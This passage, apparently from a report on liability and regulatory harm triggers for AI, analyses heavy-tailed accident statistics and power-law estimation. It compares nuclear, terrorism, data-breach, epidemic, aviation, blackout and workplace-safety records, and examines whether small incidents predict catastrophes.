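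Because a company's liability stops at $100 billion, it may not buy precautions that are worth their cost to society. A safety measure that lowers the chance of an accident by one percentage point is worth $1 billion to society but saves the company only $182 million in liability. If the measure costs $500 million, the company will not buy it unless it has another reason to. The problem is worse for measures that limit the size of an accident after it has started. An emergency shutdown system that stopped every accident before the loss exceeded $100 billion would save society an average of $82 billion per accident and save the company nothing. A company that faces only liability therefore has far too little reason to contain the largest accidents, which cause most of the harm under a heavy tail.

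Weil's punitive damages can cover larger catastrophes when there are more smaller accidents for each catastrophe. In the example with a threshold of 50 deaths, there were 34 smaller accidents per catastrophe at α = 0.5. With insurance of $10 billion, his scheme could then charge in full for catastrophes of up to $340 billion. That is less than the cost of the smallest event that counts as a catastrophe here, which is $500 billion at $10 million per life. At α = 1, with about 1,000 smaller accidents per catastrophe, the limit is $10 trillion. His scheme is therefore much more useful if the tail is only moderately heavy.

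*Underwriting the Agent Economy* discusses ways to raise more money. If an accident bankrupts the company responsible, the law could make the rest of the industry pay for the remaining damage. Companies could also form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own, or sell catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose their money if a disaster happens. If nine other companies of the same size shared the bill, $1 trillion would be available and victims could expect compensation for about 53 percent of the harm. The company that caused the accident would still pay only 18 percent, but its competitors would have a strong reason to monitor it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes the American nuclear industry's mutual as critical to that industry's effective self-regulation.

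Pooling works best when losses average out, which they may not do under a very heavy tail. Without a cap, a power law with α of 1 or less has an infinite mean. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) reviews cases where standard results about diversification and risk sharing then no longer hold, and where a common measure of how much capital an insurer should hold can be infinite. Real losses are always limited, so no insurer faces an infinite mean, but a very high limit is little help in setting a premium. Marine liability claims have such a heavy tail that they may not have a finite mean, and Albrecher and Beirlant write that simple insurance cover isn't possible for them. Reinsurers, who insure other insurers, usually take on that risk for a negotiated premium.

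### What a short record can show

All of these results depend heavily on α, and estimating it takes a lot of accidents. The standard method, which Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, recommend, uses the logarithm of each accident's size relative to the threshold:

estimated α = n / [ln(x₁/T) + ln(x₂/T) + … + ln(xₙ/T)]

where n is the number of accidents above T and the x's are their death tolls. The standard error, which measures how far the estimate is likely to be from the truth, is about α/√n.

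For example, suppose five accidents kill 60, 80, 100, 150 and 400 people. The estimate of α is 1.1, and the chance that the next event above T is a catastrophe is about one in 2,000. Then a sixth accident kills 20,000. The estimate falls to 0.57, and the chance of a catastrophe rises to about one in 55. The technology need not have changed between the two estimates, and the second could be more or less accurate than the first.

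If α is 1 and there have been ten accidents, the standard error is 0.32, and a rough 95 percent range for α runs from 0.4 to 1.6. The chance that the next event is a catastrophe is 6 percent at the low end of that range and about one in 70,000 at the high end, so the same ten accidents could support a case for strict rules or for none. Clauset and colleagues suggest a minimum of 50 observations for reliable estimates. At two events a year, collecting them would take 25 years, and the chance of a catastrophe would still be uncertain by a factor of nearly 50.

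The formula also assumes that the sizes follow a power law, which a small record can't establish. The usual quick check is to plot the share of events above each size on two logarithmic axes, where a power law makes a straight line. Clauset and colleagues did this with 100 observations each from a power law, a log-normal and an exponential distribution. All three plots looked roughly straight, though the distributions have very different tails. The researchers recommend formally testing the alternatives to a power law, but say they are hard to rule out with little data.

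Averaging past accidents is usually worse than estimating the exponent, and it tends to underestimate the expected harm. At α = 0.5, the mean event in the example kills 15,800 people, but about 85 percent of ten-accident records would have a lower average, and half would have an average below about 1,600. Three-quarters of those records would contain no catastrophe at all, although catastrophes cause 90 percent of deaths in the long run. *On the Super-Additivity and Estimation Biases of Quantile Contributions* (Taleb and Douady, 2014) shows that samples from a heavy tail generally understate how much of the total comes from the largest events.

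Sokolov and Eliazar (2009), in *Sampling from naturally truncated power laws*, calculated how large the error in a sample average is. They studied networks in which the number of links at each point follows a capped power law, but the mathematics applies to other capped quantities. When α is 0.5 and a researcher samples 1 percent of the network, the typical sample average is about 1 percent of the true average, and a sample average has about a 6 percent chance of exceeding the true one. They found no such systematic underestimate when α is above 1.

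That is less reassuring if α is only slightly above 1, because the average then takes so many observations to stabilize. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* considers the power law behind the "80/20" rule, in which a fifth of the people own four-fifths of the wealth. Its exponent is a little above 1, and 92 percent of observations fall below the true mean. The average needs about a hundred billion observations to become as stable as the average of 30 observations from a bell curve. Lighter tails require far fewer, and *How Much Data Do You Need?* (2018) reports that 543 observations are enough when α = 3.

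A better method is to estimate α first and calculate the mean from it, because this uses the pattern of smaller accidents to allow for large ones that have not happened yet. For the five made-up accidents, the plain average is 158 deaths, while the mean implied by α = 1.1 and the cap of 5 million is about 370. After the sixth accident, the plain average rises to about 3,500 and the implied mean to about 9,300.

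Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, applied a version of this method to 565 wars and other mass killings from the past two thousand years, with death tolls scaled up to the present population. The tail was so heavy that the mean appeared to be infinite. Because no war can kill more people than there are, they capped the death toll at the world's population, 7.2 billion. They then calculated the "shadow mean", the average that the whole distribution implies, including wars larger than any so far. Among conflicts with more than 145,000 scaled deaths, the recorded average was 17.7 million and the shadow mean was 36.9 million. With other thresholds, the shadow mean was between 1.9 and 2.9 times the recorded average.

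Historians' figures for ancient wars are often little better than guesses, but this didn't matter much. Cirillo and Taleb randomly removed up to a tenth of the larger conflicts 100,000 times, and the mean still appeared infinite in more than 99 percent of cases. The extrapolation is weaker, because no war has killed more than 19 percent of the people alive at the time, and the shadow mean depends on the same power law continuing well past that worst case. If something makes very large wars harder to fight than the power law implies, the true mean is lower.

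In the same study, Cirillo and Taleb conclude that sixty years without a conflict that kills at least 5 million people is far too short a time to show that such conflicts have become less likely. Without any adjustment for population, these conflicts came 93 years apart on average, and the gaps typically differed from that average by more than a century. Ten years without a major AI accident would be even weaker evidence that accidents had become less likely, because the systems in use at the end would be very different from those at the start.

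Planning for the worst accident so far does not avoid the problem either. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* describes a town that builds its levees to the height of the worst flood on record, even though that flood must itself have exceeded an earlier record. If accidents are independent and their distribution stays the same, the eleventh accident has a one in eleven chance of being the worst yet, however heavy the tail is. But a heavier tail makes a new record exceed the old one by more. Well below any cap, the new record is typically about 1.4 times the old one at α = 2, two times at α = 1 and four times at α = 0.5.

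AI has hardly any such record. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues write in *Dark Speculation* (2025) that nobody has observed or even anticipated many of the risks from the most advanced AI, so analysts cannot list the events they would assign probabilities to. They propose that one group write detailed catastrophe scenarios and a separate group, working like insurance underwriters, estimate how likely each one is and what it would cost. They accept that this will not remove the uncertainty. The alternative is to borrow an exponent from a field with a longer history of accidents, which is reasonable only if AI accidents happen in a similar way.

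## How accident severity is distributed in other fields

Some fields have long enough records for researchers to estimate a tail exponent, α. The estimates range from about 0.55 for the cost of nuclear accidents to about 1.4 for deaths in terrorist attacks. An event a thousand times larger than the threshold is about 300 times more likely when α is 0.55 than when it is 1.4.

### Testing a power law against its rivals

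A straight line on logarithmic axes is weak evidence of a power law, and its slope can be a poor estimate of the exponent. Clauset and colleagues drew 10,000 random numbers from a power law with an exponent of 1.5. When they sorted the numbers into size ranges and fitted a line to the plotted counts, they got an exponent of 0.39, while the standard formula gave 1.50.

In their own procedure, the researcher first estimates α and the cut-off above which the power law seems to hold. The researcher then generates many artificial data sets from the fitted curve and counts how many fit a power law worse than the real data do. If fewer than a tenth do, the researcher rejects the power law. Otherwise, the researcher fits other distributions to the same events and compares likelihoods, meaning how probable the observed events are under each curve.

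The usual alternative to a power law is the log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the sizes follow a bell curve. It tends to arise when many independent factors multiply. The damage from a fire, for example, depends on how fast it spreads, how long it burns and how much the building is worth. A wide log-normal may differ noticeably from a power law only at the largest sizes, where there are few or no events.

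Clauset and colleagues applied the procedure to 24 data sets that people had thought might follow power laws, and ruled out a power law for some of them. Such claims often fail because the original researcher saw a straight line on a log-log plot and never tried another curve. Clauset and colleagues write that even when a power law passes the tests, the most anyone can conclude is that the observations are consistent with it.

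### Nuclear accidents

In *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015) collected data on 174 accidents from 1946 to 2014, at reactors and elsewhere in the nuclear fuel cycle. Each accident killed someone or did at least $50,000 of damage. They converted the losses into 2013 dollars, counted each death as $6 million, and analysed the accidents that cost more than $20 million, because smaller ones often go unreported.

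For the 59 such accidents after 1980, α was about 0.55, with a standard error of roughly 0.07. It stayed between 0.5 and 0.6 for any cut-off from $20 million to $1 billion. Fukushima cost $166 billion, about 60 percent of the total for all 174 accidents.

Wheatley and colleagues analysed the later accidents separately because their costs were distributed differently. Among accidents above the cut-off, the median cost fell from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards, while the tail became heavier. They suggest that both changes resulted from reforms after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, when the industry introduced full-scale control room simulators and new emergency procedures. On this view, the reforms prevented moderate accidents but not extreme ones.

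Their list of the fifteen costliest accidents gives this only limited support. Eleven happened before 1980. The heavier tail depends mostly on the top three (Fukushima, Chernobyl and a 1995 accident at Tsuruga in Japan), which all happened later, when the world had many more reactors. Wheatley and colleagues also think companies reported more small accidents after Three Mile Island, which would have lowered the median even if safety had not changed.

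When both periods were combined, a single power law fit the data poorly. The log-normal made the data about 150 times as probable, far more than its one extra parameter would explain. A power law that changes slope at $800 million, with α = 0.87 above that point, fit about as well as the log-normal.

The power law and the log-normal agree within the range of the record but diverge beyond it. Under both, an accident that has already cost more than $1 billion has a little under a 2 percent chance of exceeding $100 billion. Its chance of exceeding $10 trillion is about one in 3,000 under the power law and one in 38,000 under the log-normal. If the power law uses the post-1980 exponent of 0.55, that chance is one in 160. No accident so far has been large enough to show which curve is right.

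The nuclear industry usually estimates its risk through probabilistic safety analysis, in which engineers list the ways a plant could fail and assign each one a probability and an amount of damage. This method predicts a thin tail, while recorded losses follow a power law, according to *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012). Defenders of the method reply that the problem is how analysts apply it, because they often consider only normal operation and failures that start inside the plant. Leaving out external causes is a serious omission if Ayoub and Sornette are right. In *Comprehensive empirical assessment of nuclear power risks* (2022), they studied a large database of accident precursors and attributed 95 percent of the risk to external factors.

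Forecasts based on nuclear accident data have also changed as researchers revised the data. The 2015 analysis gave a 50 percent chance of another accident as costly as Fukushima within 50 years. The published version (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2017) lengthened that period to between 60 and 150 years. Chernobyl and Fukushima made up a little over 70 percent of all costs in the 2015 data, but 84 percent in *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2016), even though the later data set included more accidents. The researchers must have changed their cost estimates considerably.

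In the newest analysis, *Search for Scaling Laws in Nuclear and Radiological Events*, Pazsit and Avdic (2026) conclude only that severity "may follow a power law", based on two databases. They also find that the times between events follow an exponential distribution, as expected if accidents happen independently and at a steady rate.

### Whether the worst nuclear accidents are a class apart

The best statistical evidence for a separate catastrophic mode comes from radiation, not cost. The Nuclear Accident Magnitude Scale scores an accident as

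M = log₁₀(20R)

where R is the radiation released, in terabecquerels, so each extra point means ten times as much radiation. Wheatley and colleagues had scores for 33 events. Between 2 and 5 the scores fit a power law in R well. Four accidents score far higher: Kyshtym in the Soviet Union (7.3), Fukushima (7.5), Three Mile Island (7.9) and Chernobyl (8.0). The next highest is only a little above 5, so even the smallest of the four released about a hundred times as much radiation as any other accident on the scale. Wheatley and colleagues suggest that beyond some point an accident becomes uncontrollable and one failure leads to another.

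To test this, they fitted two models to the 15 events with scores above 3.5. The first was a plain power law, and the second added a separate group of accidents with scores clustered around 7.7. The second model fitted better, with a p-value of 0.04, meaning that chance alone would produce so large an improvement about 4 percent of the time.

The result depends on the choice of test and data. Wheatley and Sornette (2015), in *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails*, report a p-value of 0.01 for what looks like the same fit with 15 events, and 0.06 with 20. Two other tests on the 15 events gave 0.13 and 0.48. They argue that those tests are bad at detecting outliers that lie close together, and their simulations support this. But they preferred the test for clusters after seeing that the four accidents formed one, so its low p-value is weaker evidence than it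 appears.

Outlier tests are also unreliable when they use the wrong curve for ordinary events. Wheatley and Sornette simulated samples of 30 numbers that contained no outliers but had a somewhat heavier tail than the curve used in the tests. Tests designed to give a false alarm 10 percent of the time gave one 30 to 50 percent of the time. A standard check of whether the curve fit the data missed the problem in half the samples.

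Janczura and Weron (2011), in *Black swans or dragon kings?*, call dragon kings, or extreme outliers, "a model dependent feature" and illustrate this with American catastrophe losses. An earlier analysis had fitted one curve to all the losses from the 1990s, and Hurricane Andrew and the Northridge earthquake looked like outliers. When Janczura and Weron extended the data to 2004 and fitted a power law only to the largest losses, with an exponent of 0.97, neither those two events nor the attack on the World Trade Center stood out.

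The evidence is even weaker for the cost of nuclear accidents. The p-values for the three costliest accidents after 1980 are around 0.1, and Wheatley and colleagues note that these accidents lie roughly on a straight line. Sornette and a co-author admit in *Dragon-kings* that this is "a very delicate and difficult field", partly because data are scarce.

The physical argument is more convincing than the p-values. Three of the four accidents were reactors whose fuel melted, and melted fuel can release far more radiation than an ordinary leak. But a gap in size does not mean that the larger accidents started from different causes. A meltdown can start with an equipment fault that would have done no harm at another plant, so smaller accidents could still be useful precursors, even though their size can't be used to predict how bad a meltdown would be.

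### Terrorist attacks, data breaches and epidemics

Terrorism has a larger record and a lighter tail. Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007), in *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, used a database of attacks from 1968 to June 2006, of which 9,101 had killed at least one person. A power law with α = 1.38 (standard error 0.06) fitted the 547 attacks above a cut-off of 12 deaths and easily passed the goodness-of-fit test. (They print 2.38, which is the exponent of the density.) They rejected the log-normal but did not test other alternatives.

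The death toll alone does not make the September 11, 2001 attack on New York an outlier. The database records 2,749 deaths there, and if 547 attacks follow this power law, the chance that at least one is that deadly is about one in four. The attack also accounts for only about 7 percent of all deaths in the record, far less than Fukushima's share of nuclear costs.

Clauset, Young and Gleditsch infer that severe attacks should not need "qualitatively different explanations" from minor ones. This goes beyond the data, because attacks that use quite different methods can still fit one curve. A security service that had studied a hundred car bombs would have learned little about protecting cockpits. *The developmental dynamics of terrorist organizations* (2009) makes a better argument by comparing attacks with earthquakes, since small earthquakes help explain large ones. But in that case, seismologists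 know that the same physical processes produce both.

Data breaches have a heavier tail. *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2008) covers 956 thefts or losses of personal data, mostly in the United States, between 2000 and November 2008, and measures severity by the number of people whose details were exposed. Above a cut-off of 70,000 people, α was 0.7 ± 0.1. The largest breach, at the retailer TJX, affected more than 90 million people, over a thousand times the cut-off.

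The number of data breaches rose steeply until July 2006, but their sizes kept the same distribution throughout. The distributions were also similar across companies, universities, government agencies and medical institutions, despite their different security rules. With an exponent this low, doubling the length of the record multiplies the total number of exposed identities by about 2.6, even if breaches happen at a constant rate, because a longer record is likely to include a larger worst case.

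Maillart and Sornette compared the power law with only one family of alternatives, the stretched exponential, and the two fitted the data equally well above the cut-off. *Aggregate Cyber-Risk Management in the IoT Age* (2021) reports that researchers have also fitted a log-normal to breach sizes and a capped power law to the largest breaches. A cap makes sense because nobody can steal more records than an organisation holds. Maillart and Sornette found that the largest losses rise with the number of employees to the power 1.3, so an organisation twice the size has a worst breach about two and a half times as large. They infer that once hackers have broken in, taking many records is not much harder than taking a few. If so, a small breach can reveal the same weakness as a large one.

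A power law fitted to a database of past epidemics would have given no reason to expect AIDS, which the database leaves out. Wheatley and Sornette fitted the curve to 168 epidemics since 1960 that each killed more than 300 people, and found α = 1.05 with a standard error of 0.08. The fit was good. But by their figures AIDS has killed about 36 million people, and if all 168 epidemics followed the fitted curve, the chance that any of them would kill that many is about one in a thousand. AIDS spreads for years before its victims fall ill, unlike most of the diseases in the data.

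### Why aircraft crashes are different

We can tell roughly how bad an airline crash can be without knowing the exponent of the severity distribution. The largest airliner, the Airbus A380, is allowed to carry up to 853 passengers. The deadliest accident, a 1977 runway collision between two jumbo jets in Tenerife, killed 583 people.

Suppose a rule is triggered by the first crash that kills more than 50 people. A single crash can kill at most about 17 times that many. Even if the tail below that cap were as heavy as α = 0.5, the average crash above the threshold would kill about 200 people, compared with 15,800 in the earlier example, which had the same threshold and exponent but a cap of 5 million. Learning from one crash at a time can therefore work in aviation, provided that regulators do learn.

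An airliner's capacity limits only the number of deaths on board. Most of the people who died in New York on September 11 were in the buildings, and the death toll was more than three times the capacity of the largest airliner. So a technology's ordinary accidents may have a natural limit that does not apply to deliberate misuse.

### When preventing small failures makes large ones likelier

Data from several countries suggest that large blackouts also follow a power law, according to *For the Grid and Through the Grid* (2010). It quotes a warning from blackout researchers Ian Dobson, Benjamin Carreras and colleagues that some ways of preventing small blackouts could eventually raise the risk of large ones.

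Their explanation is that a power grid changes in response to its own failures. Demand grows steadily, and companies save money by using their existing lines as fully as possible, so the grid moves closer to its limits. After a blackout, engineers upgrade the equipment, and the grid moves away from its limits. Over the years it settles near the point where failures begin to spread.

If a power grid has 20 percent spare capacity and demand grows by 2 percent a year, the spare capacity runs out in about nine years without upgrades. Normally, a few small blackouts would happen before then and prompt the company to build new lines. But if the operators find a way to keep overloaded lines running, the small blackouts stop, and so do the upgrades. More and more lines then reach their limits together, and when one fails, the neighbouring lines cannot carry the extra load.

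Preventing small blackouts doesn't always have this effect. *Topological Analysis and Mitigation Strategies for Cascading Failures in Power Grid Networks* (2012) describes research in which three measures reduced the risk of large blackouts: making overloaded lines less likely to fail, allowing failures only after several lines are overloaded, and adding spare generating capacity. The researchers nevertheless warned that sensible measures can backfire. On the real American grid, large blackouts did not become less frequent between 1984 and 2006 despite efforts to prevent them. Those efforts may have backfired, or they may just have been too weak.

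A harm trigger with a low threshold could cause the same problem, because it makes regulators respond to small harms, and the easiest response is often to stop that kind of harm. If they judge the new rule by how many small accidents still happen, a rule that hides the strain on the system will look as good as one that relieves it. Weil worried that AI companies might remove warnings to save money, but grid operators could do so while trying in good faith to prevent blackouts. A regulator who also measured spare capacity, or its equivalent in another industry, would be more likely to notice the hidden strain.

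The nuclear record gives evidence for both sides. After Three Mile Island, moderate accidents seem to have become less frequent and the tail heavier, as in the blackout pattern, although this result depends on very few extreme events. After Chernobyl, accidents per reactor fell considerably, but the distribution of their costs was much the same in the 1980s as from 1990 to 2014. If accidents become half as frequent and the distribution of their sizes stays the same, large accidents also become half as frequent. The industry's response to Chernobyl therefore probably reduced the risk of another disaster, although it did not prevent Fukushima.

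Anyone who borrows an exponent from another field for AI also has to decide which field AI resembles, because the fields differ in how severe their accidents can get and in how closely small accidents resemble large ones.

| Field | Exponent α | Is severity capped? | Do large events look like scaled-up small ones? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear accidents after 1980 (cost) | 0.5–0.6 | No cap visible in the record | Disputed; the largest radiation releases may form a separate group |
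| Data breaches (people affected) | 0.7 ± 0.1 | Yes, by the records an organisation holds | Yes |
| American catastrophe losses (cost) | 0.97 | No cap visible in the record | Yes, if the curve is fitted only to the tail |
| Epidemics since 1960 (deaths) | 1.05 ± 0.08 | Only by the world's population | Not always; AIDS is far outside the fitted curve |
| Terrorist attacks (deaths) | 1.38 ± 0.06 | No cap visible in the record | In size, yes; in method, not necessarily |
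| Blackouts | Power law reported in several countries | Yes, by the size of the connected grid | Probably; small failures can spread into large ones |
| Airline crashes (deaths on board) | Matters little because of the cap | Yes, by the number of people on board | Often; the toll depends heavily on how many people were on board |

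## Whether small accidents and near misses help prevent large ones

A severity curve shows how often accidents of each size happen, but not whether preventing small accidents prevents large ones. People in workplace safety have argued about that since 1931, when Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, published *Industrial Accident Prevention*. He estimated that for every accident that caused a major injury, 29 caused minor injuries and 300 hurt nobody. Safety trainers usually draw these numbers as a triangle with the major injury at the top.

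*Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018) distinguishes between two claims people make using the triangle, that accidents of different severity occur in a regular ratio and that they have similar causes. Preventing large accidents by preventing small ones depends on the second claim, and the first is only weak evidence for it. For example, a town might have 3,000 stubbed toes for every house fire, year after year, but padding the furniture would not prevent any fires.

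### How Heinrich got his numbers

Nobody can check Heinrich's ratio, because his research files are missing. In *Reviewing Heinrich*, Manuele (2011) instead compares the four editions of Heinrich's book. In the first three, Heinrich said only that the ratio came from "a most interesting and absorbing study". In the fourth, published 28 years after the first, he said the study had covered more than 5,000 cases.

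Heinrich also changed what the ratio meant. In the first edition, all 330 accidents had the same cause. In the second they were "of the same kind", and in the third they also involved the same person. He never explained these changes or mentioned any new data. If the ratio held in his sample, about 4,500 of the 5,000 cases must have been accidents that hurt nobody, and companies in the 1920s rarely kept records of those. Manuele doubts that such a database ever existed.

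The final version of the ratio is also implausible for some kinds of accident. Manuele imagines a construction worker who backs into an unguarded opening on the tenth floor. Heinrich's ratio would give this worker a 10 in 11 chance of escaping injury.

Many people who cite the triangle misunderstand what its top level counts. Heinrich counted an injury as major if somebody reported it to an insurer or a state compensation commissioner, and as minor if it needed only first aid. He noted that most major injuries were not deaths, fractures or dismemberments. Manuele describes a safety director whose company had one death and 30 injuries that kept people off work, and who thought this confirmed the ratio. By Heinrich's definitions, all 31 cases count as major. So even if his numbers were right, they would not measure how many small accidents come before a death, let alone a disaster.

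Some of Heinrich's critics may have been unfair to him. Busch (2019), in *Heinrich's Local Rationality*, argues that several attribute claims to him that a proper reading of his work doesn't support. Rebbitt (2014), in *Pyramid Power*, cites Paul Difford, who pointed out in a reply to Manuele that nobody has produced evidence that Heinrich was wrong. But that lack of evidence doesn't justify relying on a ratio that nobody can verify.

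In the 1960s Frank Bird made a new triangle from about 1.7 million accident reports by nearly 300 companies. He found 10 minor injuries, 30 cases of property damage and 600 near misses for each major injury. Bird and his co-author George Germain later argued that if companies investigated and prevented the events at the bottom, serious injuries would fall in proportion. Others produced triangles of their own, and Rebbitt sets several of them side by side:

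| Study | Events for each one in the top category |
|---|---|
| Heinrich, 1931 | 1 major injury, 29 minor injuries, 300 without injury |
| Bird and Germain, 1969 | 1 major injury, 10 minor injuries, 30 with property damage, 600 without injury |
| Fletcher, 1972 | 1 major injury, 19 minor injuries, 175 with damage only or near misses |
| Tye, 1975 | 1 death, 3 minor injuries, 50 first-aid cases, 80 with property damage, 400 without injury |
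| British survey, 1990 | 1 death, 280 major injuries, 1,320 absences of three or more days, 1,975 minor injuries |
| British survey, 1995–96 | 1 death, 207 major injuries, 1,402 absences of three or more days, 2,754 minor injuries |

The studies must define their injury categories differently, because Tye has three minor injuries per death while the British surveys have more than 200 major injuries per death. The ratio also varies a lot by industry. In British data, construction had 3,569 events without injury for each reportable injury, and oil production had 126. Rebbitt concludes that a universal ratio is useless but that a company can still learn from its own. For example, if near-miss reports suddenly fall relative to injuries, people may have stopped reporting near misses.

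In American insurance data, small claims became less frequent faster than large ones, whereas both would have fallen at the same rate if the triangle had kept its shape as workplaces became safer. Manuele cites inflation-adjusted figures for workers' compensation claims in 1999 and 2003. Claims of less than $2,000 fell the most. Claims of $10,000 to $50,000 fell about a third as much, and those above $50,000 about a fifth as much. This is good evidence against equal reductions, but serious claims did still fall, and some of the drop in small ones may have come from employers discouraging people from filing them.

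### Evidence from mines, airlines and building sites

The best evidence for a link comes from American mines. Yorio and Moore used government records on 27,446 mines from 2000 to 2012 to test whether a mine that had more incidents in one year was more likely to have a death in the next. Deaths occurred in 668 mine-years, across 574 mines.

Larger mines have more incidents of every kind, including injuries and deaths. Yorio and Moore therefore calculated the results twice, first for each kind of incident alone and then with all four kinds together, adjusting for hours worked. The table gives the factor by which one more incident multiplies the odds of a death the following year. Deaths are rare enough that the odds and the probability are nearly the same.

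| One more incident of this kind | On its own | Adjusted for hours and other incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Injury with lost or restricted days | 1.10 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Other reportable injury | 1.19 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Reportable event without injury | 1.08 | 1.02 |

Most of the apparent link disappears after the adjustment. Ordinary injuries no longer predict deaths, but disabling injuries still do, and so, more surprisingly, do events in which nobody was hurt. These near misses probably predict deaths because, as Yorio and Moore suggest, regulators chose to record the kinds of event that kill miners. When nobody is hurt, mines have to report only particular dangers, such as explosions, floods, long-burning fires and failures of the hoists that carry miners. About three-quarters of the 22,140 events without injury were unplanned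 falls of rock from the roof or working face, which could easily have killed someone.

(Yorio and Moore say that it would take about 83 of these near misses to match one disabling injury. But odds ratios multiply, so about 25 would be enough using the unadjusted figures, and about 16 using the adjusted ones.)

They found a pattern more like a triangle when they measured severity by working days lost. After adjusting for hours, a mine that lost more than 100 days in a year had 2.7 times the odds of a death in the next year, compared with a mine that lost none. The odds were 1.75 times as high for mines that lost 17 to 100 days, and not significantly different for those that lost 16 or fewer. But they chose these groupings after seeing the data, keeping the ones where the effect changed noticeably, and this partly explains the neat pattern.

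Yorio and Moore recorded only whether a mine had any deaths in a year, so an explosion that killed twenty people counted the same as a fall that killed one. They did this partly to stop one catastrophe from distorting the results. Their findings therefore link smaller incidents to fatal accidents in general, most of which kill one person. They don't show that smaller incidents predict disasters, which is a serious limit when judging harm triggers.

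Airlines seem to show the opposite of mines. Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang, in the Flight Safety Foundation's *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (2000), compared the major American airlines from January 1990 to March 1996. They measured the risk of death as

Q = V / N

where N is the number of flights and V adds up the share of passengers killed on each one. A crash that kills everybody on board adds 1 to V, and one that kills a fifth of the passengers adds 0.2. Q is the chance that somebody who picks a flight at random will die on it.

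Minor events were a poor guide to fatal ones. Airlines with more minor events tended to have a slightly lower risk of death (Q), with correlations of −0.10 for incidents, −0.29 for nonfatal accidents and −0.34 for serious nonfatal accidents. Between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s, reported incidents and accidents per flight also doubled at the major domestic airlines, while the risk of death fell by two-thirds.

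These correlations are weak evidence against shared causes, because the country's established national airlines had only 15 fatal accidents between 1987 and 1996. USAir's Q was about five times that of the others in that decade, but had been about five times lower in the decade before. Barnett and Wang calculate that even if all the airlines had been equally safe, there was about a one in nine chance that one of them would have had such a large share of the losses. If the differences in Q were mostly luck, even a perfect measure of safety could not have predicted them.

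Learning from nonfatal events could also hide a real link between those events and later crashes. Suppose two airlines each have ten engine failures. One investigates every failure and replaces the faulty part across its fleet, while the other does nothing. The first will have fewer crashes later, although both had the same number of failures. Barnett and Wang think safety staff should learn whatever they can from nonfatal events, but they object to using the number of such events to rank airlines by safety.

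The clearest inverse relation between deaths and other accidents is in construction. In *Accidents and fatal accidents* (1998), Antti Saloniemi and Hanna Oksanen reported that deaths in Finnish construction tended to be more common where or when other accidents were less common. Yorio and Moore cite the paper to support the view that fatal and nonfatal accidents have different causes. RAND's *States with Low Workplace Nonfatal Injury Rates Have High Fatality Rates* (2012) found that US states that reported few nonfatal construction injuries tended to have high death rates, and vice versa.

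Minor injuries are unlikely to protect builders from death, so something else must explain why states with few reported injuries had many deaths. Those states tended to have weaker unions, lower wages and lower compensation for injured workers. Workers there have less to gain from reporting an injury and may have more to lose. The nonfatal rates also come from employers' reports, while the fatal rates come from a census of deaths, according to CDC's *Measuring Workplace Risks across States*.

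Under-reporting alone can reverse the correlation between injuries and deaths. Suppose 10 in every 100 builders are injured each year in one state and 6 in another, and the first state also has more deaths. If employers report 30 percent of injuries in the first state and 80 percent in the second, the official rates will be 3 and 4.8 per 100. The state with more deaths then appears to have fewer injuries.

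### Why the type of hazard matters

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, restarted a processing unit and overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid overflowed, and its vapour exploded. The explosion killed 15 people and injured more than 170, according to the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), led by former US secretary of state James Baker.

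The panel distinguished personal safety, which covers accidents such as falls and cuts, from process safety, which means keeping dangerous materials under control. BP had been getting better at preventing ordinary injuries, but the panel concluded that the company "mistakenly interpreted improving personal injury rates" as a sign of acceptable process safety, Izundu reports in the *Oil & Gas Journal*.

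A calculation with made-up numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a refinery has several hazards. For each one, let n be the number of incidents a year, q the chance that an incident becomes fatal, and d the number of deaths if it does. Then

expected deaths a year = n₁q₁d₁ + n₂q₂d₂ + …

Suppose a refinery has 200 slips a year, each with a one in 10,000 chance of killing one person, and two overfilled towers, each with a one in 100 chance of an explosion that kills 15. Slips account for 0.02 expected deaths a year and overfilled towers for 0.3. The company runs a campaign that halves the number of slips, but it also cuts maintenance, and the number of overfilled towers rises to four. Total incidents fall from 202 to 104, which makes the refinery look about twice as safe on the manager's chart, but expected deaths almost double, from 0.32 to 0.61 a year.

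The link between small and large accidents is much stronger within one hazard. If q stays the same, halving the number of overfilled towers halves the deaths from explosions. Whether an overfilling leads to an explosion depends on conditions operators cannot count on, such as the wind and whether a nearby engine is running, so each harmless overfilling is evidence about the fatal one.

Texas City had plenty of that evidence in the years before the explosion. The Chemical Safety Board found that most earlier restarts of the unit had involved high liquid levels in the tower. It also found eight serious releases of flammable material from the same vent system, most of which BP had not investigated. These events were part of the same causal chain as the explosion, but they did not raise the injury rate because nobody was hurt. After the explosion, the Board called on BP's senior executives to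 improve incident reporting and use new indicators of safety performance.

Research on larger sets of accidents fits this explanation. Bellamy (2018) describes a Dutch database with more than 30,000 workplace accidents and 330 in which a dangerous substance escaped containment. Bellamy had argued in 2015 that analysts can use smaller accidents to help prevent major ones if they compare accidents with the same type of hazard. Yorio and Moore also cite a study of British railways by Linda Wright and Tjerk van der Schaaf that found consistent causes across minor and severe events. Even Manuele, who calls the triangle a myth, accepts that frequent accidents may predict severe ones when they involve a lot of energy, as with heavy vehicles or high-voltage equipment.

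A shared hazard is still not enough if q can change. A company might keep the number of overfillings constant but move its staff offices next to the tower, which would make each explosion deadlier. It might also fix the alarm that catches small overfillings but leave the fault that causes large ones. The number of incidents then becomes a less and less reliable measure of the risk, as it did on the power grid when operators prevented small blackouts without adding capacity.

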